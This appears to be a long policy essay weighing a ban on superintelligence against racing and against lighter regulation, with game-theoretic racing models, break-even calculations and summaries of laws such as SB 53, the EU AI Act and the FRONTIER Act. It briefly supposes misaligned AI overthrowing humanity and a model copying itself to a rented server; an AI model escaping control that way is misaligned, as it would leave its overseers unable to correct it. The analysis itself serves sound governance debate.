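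Supporters conclude that no one should build a superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public consents, the two conditions in the 2025 statement. Scher suggests that scientific agreement might require years of success in solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls against misuse. MIRI thinks the research could easily take several generations.

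Public consent is a separate ground for a ban, because people might reject even a superintelligence that scientists considered safe. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* lists economic obsolescence and losses of freedom and dignity alongside extinction. In a June speech printed in the Congressional Record (2026), Sanders argued that companies had built AI from humanity's collective knowledge without permission, so the public should control AI's future. His argument does not depend on any estimate of extinction risk, but it supports public control of AI companies at least as well as it supports a ban. Sanders used it to propose public ownership of half the stock of the largest AI companies.

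### Why it would not matter who builds it first

Supporters of a ban argue that being first to build a superintelligence has no value if no developer can control it. This is their answer to critics who warn that a ban would hand the lead to less cautious developers. MIRI writes that you would not have the artificial superintelligence (ASI); "the ASI has you." Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on their book's website, that it would not matter how careful or well-meaning the winner was. Alex Sobel, the sponsor of the UK bill, writes in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that such a system would endanger the country that built it as much as the rest of the world.

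Many people who worry about AI hold a weaker view, that careful developers are more likely to keep control. Suppose a careful developer has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless one has a 60% chance. A ban that moved the work from the careful developer to the careless one would triple the risk. If the chances were 95% and 99%, moving the work would hardly matter, and even a short delay would be worth having. The dispute therefore depends on how much the risk differs between developers, and someone can think the risk is high without thinking the difference is small.

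In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, models an ordinary arms race in which building weapons costs one unit and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten units. Grace then changes the game so that if either player builds, both lose everything they own. This loss is certain in one version and has a 50% chance in another. The table shows one player's average result.

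| Who builds | Arms race | Certain doom | 50% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only this player | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the rival | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both players | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, building superintelligence is the better choice whatever the rival does, but if doom is certain, building is always the worse choice. If the chance of doom is 50%, each player does best to copy the other, so both can hold back if each trusts the other to do the same. With these payoffs, a player should always build if the chance of doom is below 45% and never build if it is above 90%.

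Grace made up the numbers to illustrate the argument, and she counted extinction as no worse than losing the race. If extinction is ten times as bad, a player whose rival holds back should build only when the risk is below about 8%. But a player whose rival is already building should still join at any risk below 90%, because the rival's system would bring the same danger. (That changes if a second builder adds much to the danger, for instance by leaving both less time for safety work.) The claim that winning has no value therefore depends on being almost as certain of doom as MIRI is. Someone who puts the risk at 10% has a strong reason to seek an agreement with rivals, but a weaker reason to stop alone.

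Even when the risk is low, slowing down unilaterally can make sense if rivals use each other's safety research. In a more detailed model, Grace assumed that uncontrolled AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom and that the rival put all its effort into speed. The best response was still to put all effort into safety, because half of the benefit also reached the rival. The result depends on that assumption, and a rival might ignore the research or never see it.

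The essayist Gwern questions the value of winning the race even if developers can control what they build. A country that reached human-level AI a year or two before China would show everyone else that it was possible, and rivals could then copy or steal the method. Gwern challenges supporters of racing to explain what the leader would do in the meantime to make its lead last.

### Why supporters want national laws before a treaty

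MIRI says that oversight in the United States and a few allied countries would not be enough. Scher estimates that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that a pact between only the United States and China might hold for a couple of years before someone else caught up. Supporters of national bans mostly accept this, and value such laws because they might lead to an international agreement.

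One aim of a national ban is to set a norm for other countries. Browne wants the UK to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition, arguing that no state has an interest in a technology that would strip them all of sovereignty. Sobel acknowledges that the UK bill alone may not produce an international agreement, but says it would force the government to confront the threat before Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a Labour parliamentarian notes that other countries, including the United States and China, have already copied Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. But a ban would be harder to copy than a testing institute, because a country with frontier developers would have to give up something valuable.

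The same article proposes the institute as the regulator for a British ban. At present, the institute can test a company's models only if the company agrees. Any treaty would need inspectors who can recognize a dangerous training run, and a national law would let a government start preparing those inspectors before negotiations finish.

A domestic ban could also make a country more credible when it asks rivals to stop. If the United States asked China to stop while American companies kept going, Chinese officials might reasonably suspect a trick to slow them down. But a country that has already stopped has less to offer in return for a rival's restraint. A law that took effect only when rivals passed their own would preserve that bargaining power, though rivals might doubt that it would ever take effect. Grace adds that if fear of China is all that prevents the United States from slowing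 down, China could propose that both slow down.

### How common restraint is

Supporters also have to show that stopping is possible, since many people assume that someone will build any technology that is feasible and valuable. Grace disputes this with a list of valuable technologies that countries have slowed down over safety or ethics, including nuclear power, genetically modified food and human cloning. Countries have mostly avoided editing the genes of human embryos, though they have no explicit agreement against it, and China imprisoned a scientist who did it. Progress can be slow even without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but no one seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

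These cases show that technology can be stopped, but most of them are weak guides to frontier AI. Cloning people would bring little profit or military power, while investors expect frontier AI to be enormously profitable. Neglect delayed penicillin, whereas stopping AI would mean restraining companies that badly want to build it. Grace only tentatively favours slowing AI down, and mainly argues that people should stop dismissing the idea. Grace thinks even a delay of a year or two would give researchers time to work on safety and governments time to change their minds.

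One example on the list also shows that restraint can do harm. According to Grace, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterial infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

### Criminal penalties for an unproven risk

Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, objects that the central thesis of Yudkowsky and Soares's book "remains unproven". The thesis depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. A sceptic can fairly ask why people should face 20 years in prison over a danger no one has demonstrated.

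Scher replies that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, since governments already strictly regulate the nuclear industry and others over risks that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. But the survey measures only opinion, while engineers can estimate a nuclear plant's risks partly from records of how often pumps and valves fail.

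In December, Sanders said that critics might be right about AI and added, "I would rather be safe than sorry." That reasoning alone would justify banning almost anything that someone fears. A better argument for acting early is that lawsuits after the fact, the usual alternative, cannot deter a disaster that would leave no court to hear the case. This supports stopping a dangerous project in advance, but a licensing system could also do that, with prison only for those who evade it.

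### The benefits a ban would forgo

A superintelligence that people could control might cure diseases and make the world much richer, and a ban would delay those gains. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. A 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so by this rough calculation, a ban that removed the whole risk would be worth more than a century of delay.

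If superintelligence could prevent every death, however, the same ban would be worth a delay of only about 13 years, and Scher's proposed halt could last decades. A ban that removed only part of the risk would be worth a shorter delay. Supporters can answer that these calculations leave out all the future generations who would never exist if humanity went extinct.

Their more common reply is that narrow AI, which does one kind of task, would remain lawful and could deliver many of the benefits. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* praises specialised AI for advancing science and medicine, and Grace suggests that work on narrow medical systems might do more for longevity than a race to build general ones. Scher's treaty would exempt uses such as self-driving cars. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded FLI, proposes a broader rule that would let developers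 build systems that are highly autonomous, general or intelligent, or any two of these, but not all three.

The reply holds well for existing products, since people could keep using today's models under Scher's treaty, but it is weaker for new ones. The treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, about what the protein model ESM3 used, so a larger successor would need an exemption. It would also restrict research into better training methods, which narrow and general AI often share. ESM3, for example, uses the transformer, the design behind today's language models. By one estimate that Scher cites, the transformer cut the compute needed for a given level of ability to about a seventh. If a similar ban on research had prevented its invention, biologists would have gone without a useful tool.

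Some benefits also depend on generality. A model that can read papers, write code and plan experiments is useful in a laboratory because it combines those skills, and a capable agent of this kind comes close to the combination Aguirre wants to avoid. A ban confined to superintelligence would leave such a model legal, but the September bill might outlaw it because of its pause and its clause on precursor traits.

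## The case that restricting research backfires

Many opponents of restricting AI claim that a ban or pause would leave people in greater danger than no restriction at all. This claim is more damaging than the objection that a ban would delay AI's benefits, which supporters could answer by saying that safety is worth the wait. Writers on technology have made much the same claim since 2000, when the machines they were arguing about were hypothetical.

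### The replies to Bill Joy

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in Wired titled "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". Joy feared that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) would produce things that could copy themselves and escape human control. He proposed "relinquishment", meaning that people would stop developing the most dangerous technologies and pursuing some kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons. Such weapons took enormous effort to create but were easy to copy, so American research could have armed rogue states and terrorists.

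Max More, a philosopher who championed new technology, replied a month later in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought worldwide relinquishment had practically no chance, because the technologies promised cures and military power to anyone who kept developing them. If only some people gave them up, he argued, that would mean "disarming the responsible" while hateful and authoritarian people carried on. He concluded that open societies should speed up so that they would have defences ready. He also valued the unfettered search for knowledge so highly that he thought relinquishment might be the wrong choice even if it improved humanity's odds of survival. Readers who put survival first can accept his prediction without sharing this view.

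In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) shared many of Joy's fears but thought that abandoning whole fields would push them underground, where terrorists and other irresponsible people would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. He did accept what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists should not build devices able to replicate in the natural environment. He objected to the breadth of Joy's proposal, and his objection relied on nanotechnology being spread across countless separate projects with different goals. In 2026, a few companies with enormous data centres develop frontier AI, and they would find it much harder to go underground.

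### From rogue states to racing laboratories

A decade later, John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, applied the argument to AI in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He wrote that regulating AI research would be impossible "without empowering the worst nations on earth". Armies depend on computing, so if the United States gave up AI, rogue states would have more reason to develop it. He also expected a treaty to fail, because international institutions could not reliably verify limits even on nuclear weapons, which require large facilities, and AI research "can be done in a garage".

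The remark about the garage was reasonable in 2010 but describes frontier training poorly today. A person in a garage can still have a good idea, or modify a model that someone else has trained. McGinnis's objection to Joy's suggestion that scientists take an oath not to work on dangerous technologies holds up better. He replied that even scientists who wanted to keep the oath would struggle, because no one can predict which discoveries will advance AI. Anyone drafting a ban on research that "could lead to" superintelligence has the same problem.

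McGinnis also thought people exaggerated the danger. Humans evolved to put themselves first, but evolution would not directly shape AI, so he thought researchers had a good chance of building harmless AI. He wanted the government to fund that work, and trusted the United States and other advanced democracies to take more care than their rivals.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, contributed two ideas that people now use on opposite sides of the debate. One is the technological completion conjecture, which the reference entry *Technological completion conjecture* defines as the hypothesis that people will eventually obtain every technological capability that the laws of physics allow. Bostrom added the condition that scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease. The conjecture therefore can't show that a ban is futile, because a strict worldwide ban would be an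 attempt to end one kind of effort. It also gives no date, so a ban could delay superintelligence for fifty years without contradicting it.

Bostrom also describes a race dynamic in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If several projects are close to building powerful AI and the first to succeed will gain a great deal, each may sacrifice safety to improve its chance of winning. According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom wanted competitors to start collaborating early, before any of them knew who would benefit most. This is closer to an argument for agreed limits than against them.

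More recently, Bostrom has favoured speed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Under many of the models' assumptions, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Bostrom warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good". The models consider only the interests of people who already exist, who will all eventually die without some medical breakthrough. Counting future generations would favour more patience. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

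Nora Belrose, a machine learning researcher, made the fullest version of the argument in September 2023, six months after the open letter that asked for a pause. Belrose argued that the pause governments would actually adopt would differ from the one campaigners would design, and would probably cover only some Western countries. In those countries, illegal laboratories might train models remotely on foreign chips. The least cautious researchers would take jobs with foreign companies, perhaps without leaving home, and governments outside the pause would try to attract investment while they had the chance to get ahead.

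Belrose expected a pause to hurt safety research too. Researchers learn how to control AI by testing their methods on capable models, and before GPT-3 in 2020 they had little to study and produced mostly theory. A pause in 2023 would have confined them to GPT-4. This objection is weaker now, because a pause would leave researchers with models that can automate AI research and break into other companies' systems, which would give them enough to study for years. The objection still applies to the Sanders–Casar bill, whose clause on precursor traits could forbid researchers to possess those models.

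### The argument in Washington

The Trump administration presents AI as a contest that the United States must win. In a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, Trump wrote that the country is racing its adversaries for supremacy and that American companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation. When the New York Times asked Vice President JD Vance in a May 2025 interview whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and Americans might end up under the power of Chinese AI.

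The administration's own conduct does not entirely fit this account. Officials argued that letting Nvidia sell an advanced chip to China would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but more chips would also help those companies catch up.

The administration also has objections to a special AI law that are unrelated to China. Forkast reports that all G20 members, including China, endorsed the Carolina Principles on 1–2 September 2026, at a meeting co-hosted by Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The principles advise governments to apply each industry's existing rules to AI rather than create new regulators for it. Kratsios said policymakers should not treat every new technology as "a first-of-a-kind policy problem". That would be a reason to avoid a special law even if every country obeyed it.

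Sanders and Casar announced their bill the next day, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, responded at once. In *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, argues that China will keep developing advanced AI even if the United States stops, so the bill would give Beijing a strategic advantage "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". Castro wants safety research and testing to continue alongside development.

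Castro combines two objections that need different evidence. A ban might reduce American wealth and power, which could be true even if AI posed no danger of catastrophe. A ban might also make catastrophe more likely, but only if catastrophe is a real possibility and Chinese developers are more likely to cause it than American ones. Castro calls many of the most dire risks speculative, and argues only that a ban would leave them in place. Even that claim is too strong, because a ban that American companies obeyed would remove the risk from their own work, and they build most of the leading models.

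### The premises and who denies them

Written out, the version of the argument that concerns catastrophe has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone will build superintelligence even if one country or company stops.
2. A restriction mainly binds cautious developers, because the others evade it or are beyond its reach.
3. Who builds superintelligence first changes the risk, and a less cautious developer is more likely to cause a catastrophe.
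4. Therefore, a restriction raises the risk of catastrophe.

Grace denies that someone is bound to build superintelligent AI, citing valuable technologies that countries have held back. Joy's example of biological weapons suggests another reason to doubt this. If rivals depend on copying the leader, they also slow down when the leader stops, so it may be true that someone will build it only while the leader keeps working.

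Sanders and Casar mainly dispute the second premise. Their bill would bind the least cautious American company as firmly as the most cautious, and Sanders's office presented it as a step towards agreements to stop superintelligence "anywhere in the world". But the premise remains true of foreign developers until other countries sign such agreements.

MIRI rejects the third premise, since it expects any superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. Gwern and the paper *Against Racing to AGI* question a related assumption, that the winner of the race would gain lasting control over the losers. *Against Racing to AGI* also argues that racing would raise the risk of catastrophe by threatening nuclear stability and making safety research less likely to succeed. It recommends international cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence. Someone could therefore think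 that a national ban would backfire and still oppose a race.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the three premises alone, because it also depends on the size of the effects. A ban that greatly reduces the chance that anyone builds superintelligence can lower the total risk, even though any developer who remains is reckless.

### A break-even calculation

An example with invented numbers shows how large that reduction must be. Suppose a cautious developer has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds superintelligence first, and a reckless developer has a 30% chance. Without a ban, one of them is certain to succeed, and the cautious one is 70% likely to be first. The total risk is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30%, or 16%.

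If a ban stops only the cautious developer, and the reckless one still has a chance q of succeeding, the risk becomes 30% × q. The ban helps only if this is below 16%, so q must be below about 53%. If both developers carry the same risk, the ban helps whenever q is below 100%, since any chance that nobody succeeds lowers the risk.

In general, if p is the cautious developer's chance of being first, c is its risk and r is the reckless developer's risk, the break-even value of q is 1 − p × (1 − c/r). The risks affect this value only through their ratio, so developers with risks of 1% and 3% would have the same break-even point as the pair above.

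| Cautious developer's risk | Reckless developer's risk | Chance that the cautious one is first | Total risk without a ban | The ban helps if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 70% | 16% | 53% |
| 10% | 30% | 90% | 12% | 40% |
| 3% | 30% | 70% | 11% | 37% |
| 95% | 99% | 70% | 96% | 97% |
| 30% | 30% | 70% | 30% | 100% |

A ban is hardest to justify when the cautious developer has a long lead and is much safer than its rival. Opponents of restriction tend to describe the United States and China this way. People who think nobody can control a superintelligence are near the bottom of the table, where almost any ban that might work is worth trying.

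The value of q depends on the time period. A reckless developer might have a 20% chance of succeeding within three years of a ban and a 90% chance within twenty. Even if the developer is sure to succeed eventually, the ban can still help by giving safety research more time. But that research would have to cut the developer's risk from 30% to below 16% before the developer succeeded, and the developer would have to use the results.

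The example also assumes that the ban would not stop the reckless developer. If that developer is American too, the ban stops both developers, and q becomes the chance that someone abroad succeeds. The calculation counts only catastrophes. Someone who also fears a world under Chinese control, or who values the benefits of safe superintelligence, would support a ban only if q were lower.

### What a model of racing teams shows

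In the example, each developer's level of caution is fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model in which competition determines how careful developers are. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds AI first. Its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

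A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, while at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A high μ means that teams differ greatly in skill, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth se, so the benefit per unit of safety given up is se/μ. The harm is a higher chance of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway, which are 1/n of all races. Teams stop cutting safety when the benefit equals the harm, at s = μ/(en), or stay at full safety if that figure is 1 or more. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero if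 teams stay at full safety.

If teams know only their own capability, weaker teams take more risks than stronger ones. If everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins and only has to stay just ahead of the runner-up. It can use its whole lead for precautions, so its safety level is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with e = 1 and μ = 2.

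| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, for instance, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five.

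Supporters of restriction can cite the usual result, since a ban that removes some teams leaves fewer in the race. They can also cite the effect of enmity (e). If five teams know nothing about capabilities and μ = 2, halving e from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that countries and companies could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging their projects.

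Opponents can use the same formulas, because the effect of a ban depends on which team it removes. Suppose three teams with capabilities of 2.0, 1.2 and 1.1 know one another's strength, and e = 1. The leader is 0.8 ahead, so it chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. If a ban removes the leader, the next team is only 0.1 ahead of its rival and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If the ban removes the second team instead, the chance falls to 10%. A ban can backfire even if the developers don't differ in character, because a leader chooses more safety when it is further ahead.

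This is a good argument against removing a single American company that is far ahead, but a weaker one against banning all American companies, because the best of them are close to one another and so, by the same formula, already have little margin for safety.

In the model, the race is safest when nobody knows anything about capabilities. This counts against publishing detailed reports on each company's pace, and also against treaty inspections, since inspectors would have to learn roughly the same information. But Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that agreements need, and public information can be safer than private information when enmity and μ are both low.

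The model can't be used to determine whether a ban would work, because it assumes that some team always builds AI and that no team can stop. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well. For example, customers may reward companies for safe products, and some safety work makes AI more useful, so a company gives up less by doing it.

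### Rules that bind only the honest

A restriction can favour reckless developers even if no work moves abroad. In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, warned that rules with enough loopholes would work as an honour system. People worried about the risks would obey the spirit of the rules and drop out of AI development, while less worried people raced ahead.

The wording of the September bill could have this effect. A cautious company might decide that its coding model "greatly accelerates" AI research and delete it, while a careless competitor with a similar model could read the phrase narrowly and keep going until a prosecutor objected. A voluntary halt is the extreme case, since it depends entirely on the developer's conscience. If Anthropic stops work on its most advanced models and its competitors do not, companies willing to stop will do a smaller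 share of frontier work.

Karnofsky still thought some government restrictions could help. If everyone had shared his views, he wrote, the world would have paused at once. He thought an American moratorium on larger training runs would probably be good if Congress passed it with broad public support, even if enforcement was fairly weak at first, because it would show other countries how seriously Americans took the threat. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. He held these opinions with little confidence, and disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and that he had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

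By this reasoning, a compute threshold is less likely to backfire than a vague ban on dangerous traits, because inspectors can check compliance even if the developer is dishonest. Developers would still look for ways to build better models below the threshold, as Belrose predicted, and reckless developers would probably try hardest.

### Secret and military projects

A secret frontier project would now more plausibly belong to a state than to the underground terrorists Kurzweil imagined. A criminal group would struggle to hide a frontier data centre, but a government could put one on a military base and classify it. Some Americans already want a state project for other reasons. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or surpasses people. A ban on private development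 that exempted the armed forces would remove commercial products but not military demand.

Secrecy would make mistakes harder to notice. METR could not publish an assessment of a classified laboratory as it did of Anthropic, and an employee who resigned with a public warning, as Coxon did, might go to prison. Safety researchers elsewhere would not learn what had gone wrong. Countries that suspected each other of hiding projects would also have more reason to start their own.

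Secrecy would also handicap the project, which could recruit only people with security clearance and would lose the revenue and practical lessons that companies get from millions of users. This would lower q in the calculation above, perhaps by enough to offset some of the extra danger. Military security might also make a model harder to steal. Companies already conceal their most capable models and much of their safety evidence, so a secret project would differ less from today's situation than it seems. Governments that see AI as decisive in war may start secret projects whether or not anyone restricts companies.

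### The power needed to enforce a ban

Finally, a ban could backfire if its enforcers had to keep the forbidden technology, or something equally powerful, to stop everyone else from having it. The novelist Vernor Vinge raised this objection when Wired printed replies to Joy, criticizing forms of relinquishment that "require nonrelinquished enforcement" (quoted in *Responses to Joy in Wired*). Joy himself expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom that checking compliance would involve.

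Belrose feared that a body able to enforce a worldwide pause could become a permanent tyranny. Without such a body, countries that had paused might be tempted to attack those that had not. Yudkowsky had argued earlier in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

The less equipment dangerous AI needs, the more power governments need to enforce a ban. A month-long training run at the September bill's threshold needs about 10,000 chips, which inspectors can find without searching anyone's home. But if the compute needed fell by two-thirds each year, an equally capable model would take about 1,100 chips after two years and about 40 after five. A university or a small company could own 40 chips, so inspectors would need access to thousands of ordinary buildings. A government could slow this trend by restricting research into more efficient methods, as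 Scher's treaty would, but officials would then be policing what scientists may study.

Supporters of a ban can reply that superintelligence would also concentrate power in whichever company or government controlled it, if any did. Courts and voters can restrain a regulator more easily than they could restrain the owner of such a system. Enforcement also doesn't require a single world authority, since several governments could inspect one another. This reply is convincing for a restriction on large data centres that lasts a few years. A ban lasting decades would need far more intrusive powers, unless its enforcers could also stop methods and chips from improving.

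## The case for regulating developers without a ban

Supporters of regulation think governments can make frontier AI safer without banning its development. Developers would have to disclose risks, allow outside inspections and keep the ability to shut a model down. Because these rules would stop less work than a ban, they would give developers less reason to move that work elsewhere. Some of the rules could still favour careless or foreign competitors.

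### Early proposals

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveyed researchers' proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that performs at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains. Some proposals concerned the design or confinement of AI systems. Others were for society to do nothing, fit AGI into its laws and economy, regulate research, enhance human abilities, or give up AGI research altogether.

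Writers who favoured regulation mostly wanted to regulate research projects. Yampolskiy proposed review boards like those that oversee medical research at universities, with powers ranging from supervision to a complete ban. Richard Posner, an American judge, suggested a federal board that could forbid any project posing an undue risk to human survival. The most detailed plan was a treaty that would require countries to regulate research, or temporarily prohibit it, once a body of experts found a "reasonable level of concern".

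Sotala and Yampolskiy acknowledged that limits on AGI research might lead other countries to develop it faster. They also warned that rules could fail if developers obeyed only the letter of the law and privately thought the danger was exaggerated. They supported regulation anyway, because countries had managed to regulate many other technologies and because they considered an AGI arms race one of the worst possible outcomes. They did not know which kind of regulation would work best, and did not expect any to be adopted soon.

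### Disclosure and incident reports

California passed SB 53, the first American law on frontier AI safety, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, describes the vetoed SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the threshold for the pause in the Sanders–Casar bill. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, limit them and protect model weights. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to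 killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. These developers must also send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to large developers. Loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a developer might not have to tell the state if a model copied itself to a rented server and hurt no one.

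In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken a new California law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, which OpenAI denied, according to Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new* (2026). Because each large developer writes its own framework, such disputes are partly about whether a company kept its own promises, which gives companies a reason to promise little.

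Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* noted that New York was still considering a similar bill when California acted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it is due to take effect in January 2027. It will give large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

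The European Union's AI Act has stronger penalties. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU have had to document them. A model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk", so its developer must also notify the European Commission, test and secure the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million.

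The argument that restrictions backfire is weak against rules like these. At the rental prices used earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million. If writing and checking the reports cost $5 million a year, that would add less than 4% to the cost of one such run. A company that wanted to keep selling in Europe could not avoid the AI Act by moving abroad, because the Act applies wherever the developer is based. The rules also give large companies no advantage over small ones, because large companies have heavier duties.

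A more serious complaint is that disclosure reveals trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI sued California in December 2025 over a separate law on training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets. This largely answers the complaint, but it also lets developers hide some of what the public would most like to know.

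### Whistleblower protection

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who used it. If an employee shows in court that the warning contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

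The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did before resigning from Anthropic, would probably not qualify. The law also protects reports to officials and managers rather than posts on social media. An older California law protects other employees who report violations. In Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act has been in committee since May 2025.

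These rules cost companies almost nothing and give them little reason to relocate. They might lead a secretive company to tell fewer employees about alarming test results, although that would make the problems harder to fix.

### Outside audits

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July. It uses the same compute threshold as SB 53 and then sorts developers by size. A large developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and had revenue above $50 million. A very large one has spent at least $10 billion and had revenue above $5 billion.

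Each large developer would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it was following its own safety framework. Very large developers would also need a verifier, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework was good enough. The verifier would see unredacted records and report to the government at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. METR's study of Anthropic depended on the company's cooperation, whereas a very large developer that refused a verifier access could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. At the maximum rate, a year of penalties would total $365 million, or about 11% of what the smallest developer in this category would be spending on AI.

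King, of the Foundation for American Innovation think tank, argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that licensed verifiers can keep up with the technology better than detailed technical standards written into law. The drawback of this flexibility is that the bill sets no upper limit on catastrophic risk. It requires only that a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. A verifier who expected AI to cure most diseases could approve a model with a chance of disaster that most people would refuse to accept.

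Verifiers would also have a reason to be lenient, since each developer would choose its own verifier. The bill counters this with conflict-of-interest rules, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if models it had assessed proved too dangerous. But a verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a victim could prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

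Audits could put careful companies at a disadvantage if smaller rivals escaped them. A reckless developer that had spent $900 million in three years would have to report incidents and publish a report on each model it released, but no one would audit it. This gap in audits would grow as training methods improved. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's thresholds but not lower them, so it could not close the gap without a new law.

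### Testing before release

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill, would have the government test AI systems. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed it in September 2025, and the Senate has not passed it. Developers would have to join the Energy Department's testing programme and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Officials would try to break each system's safeguards at least as skilfully as a real attacker might.

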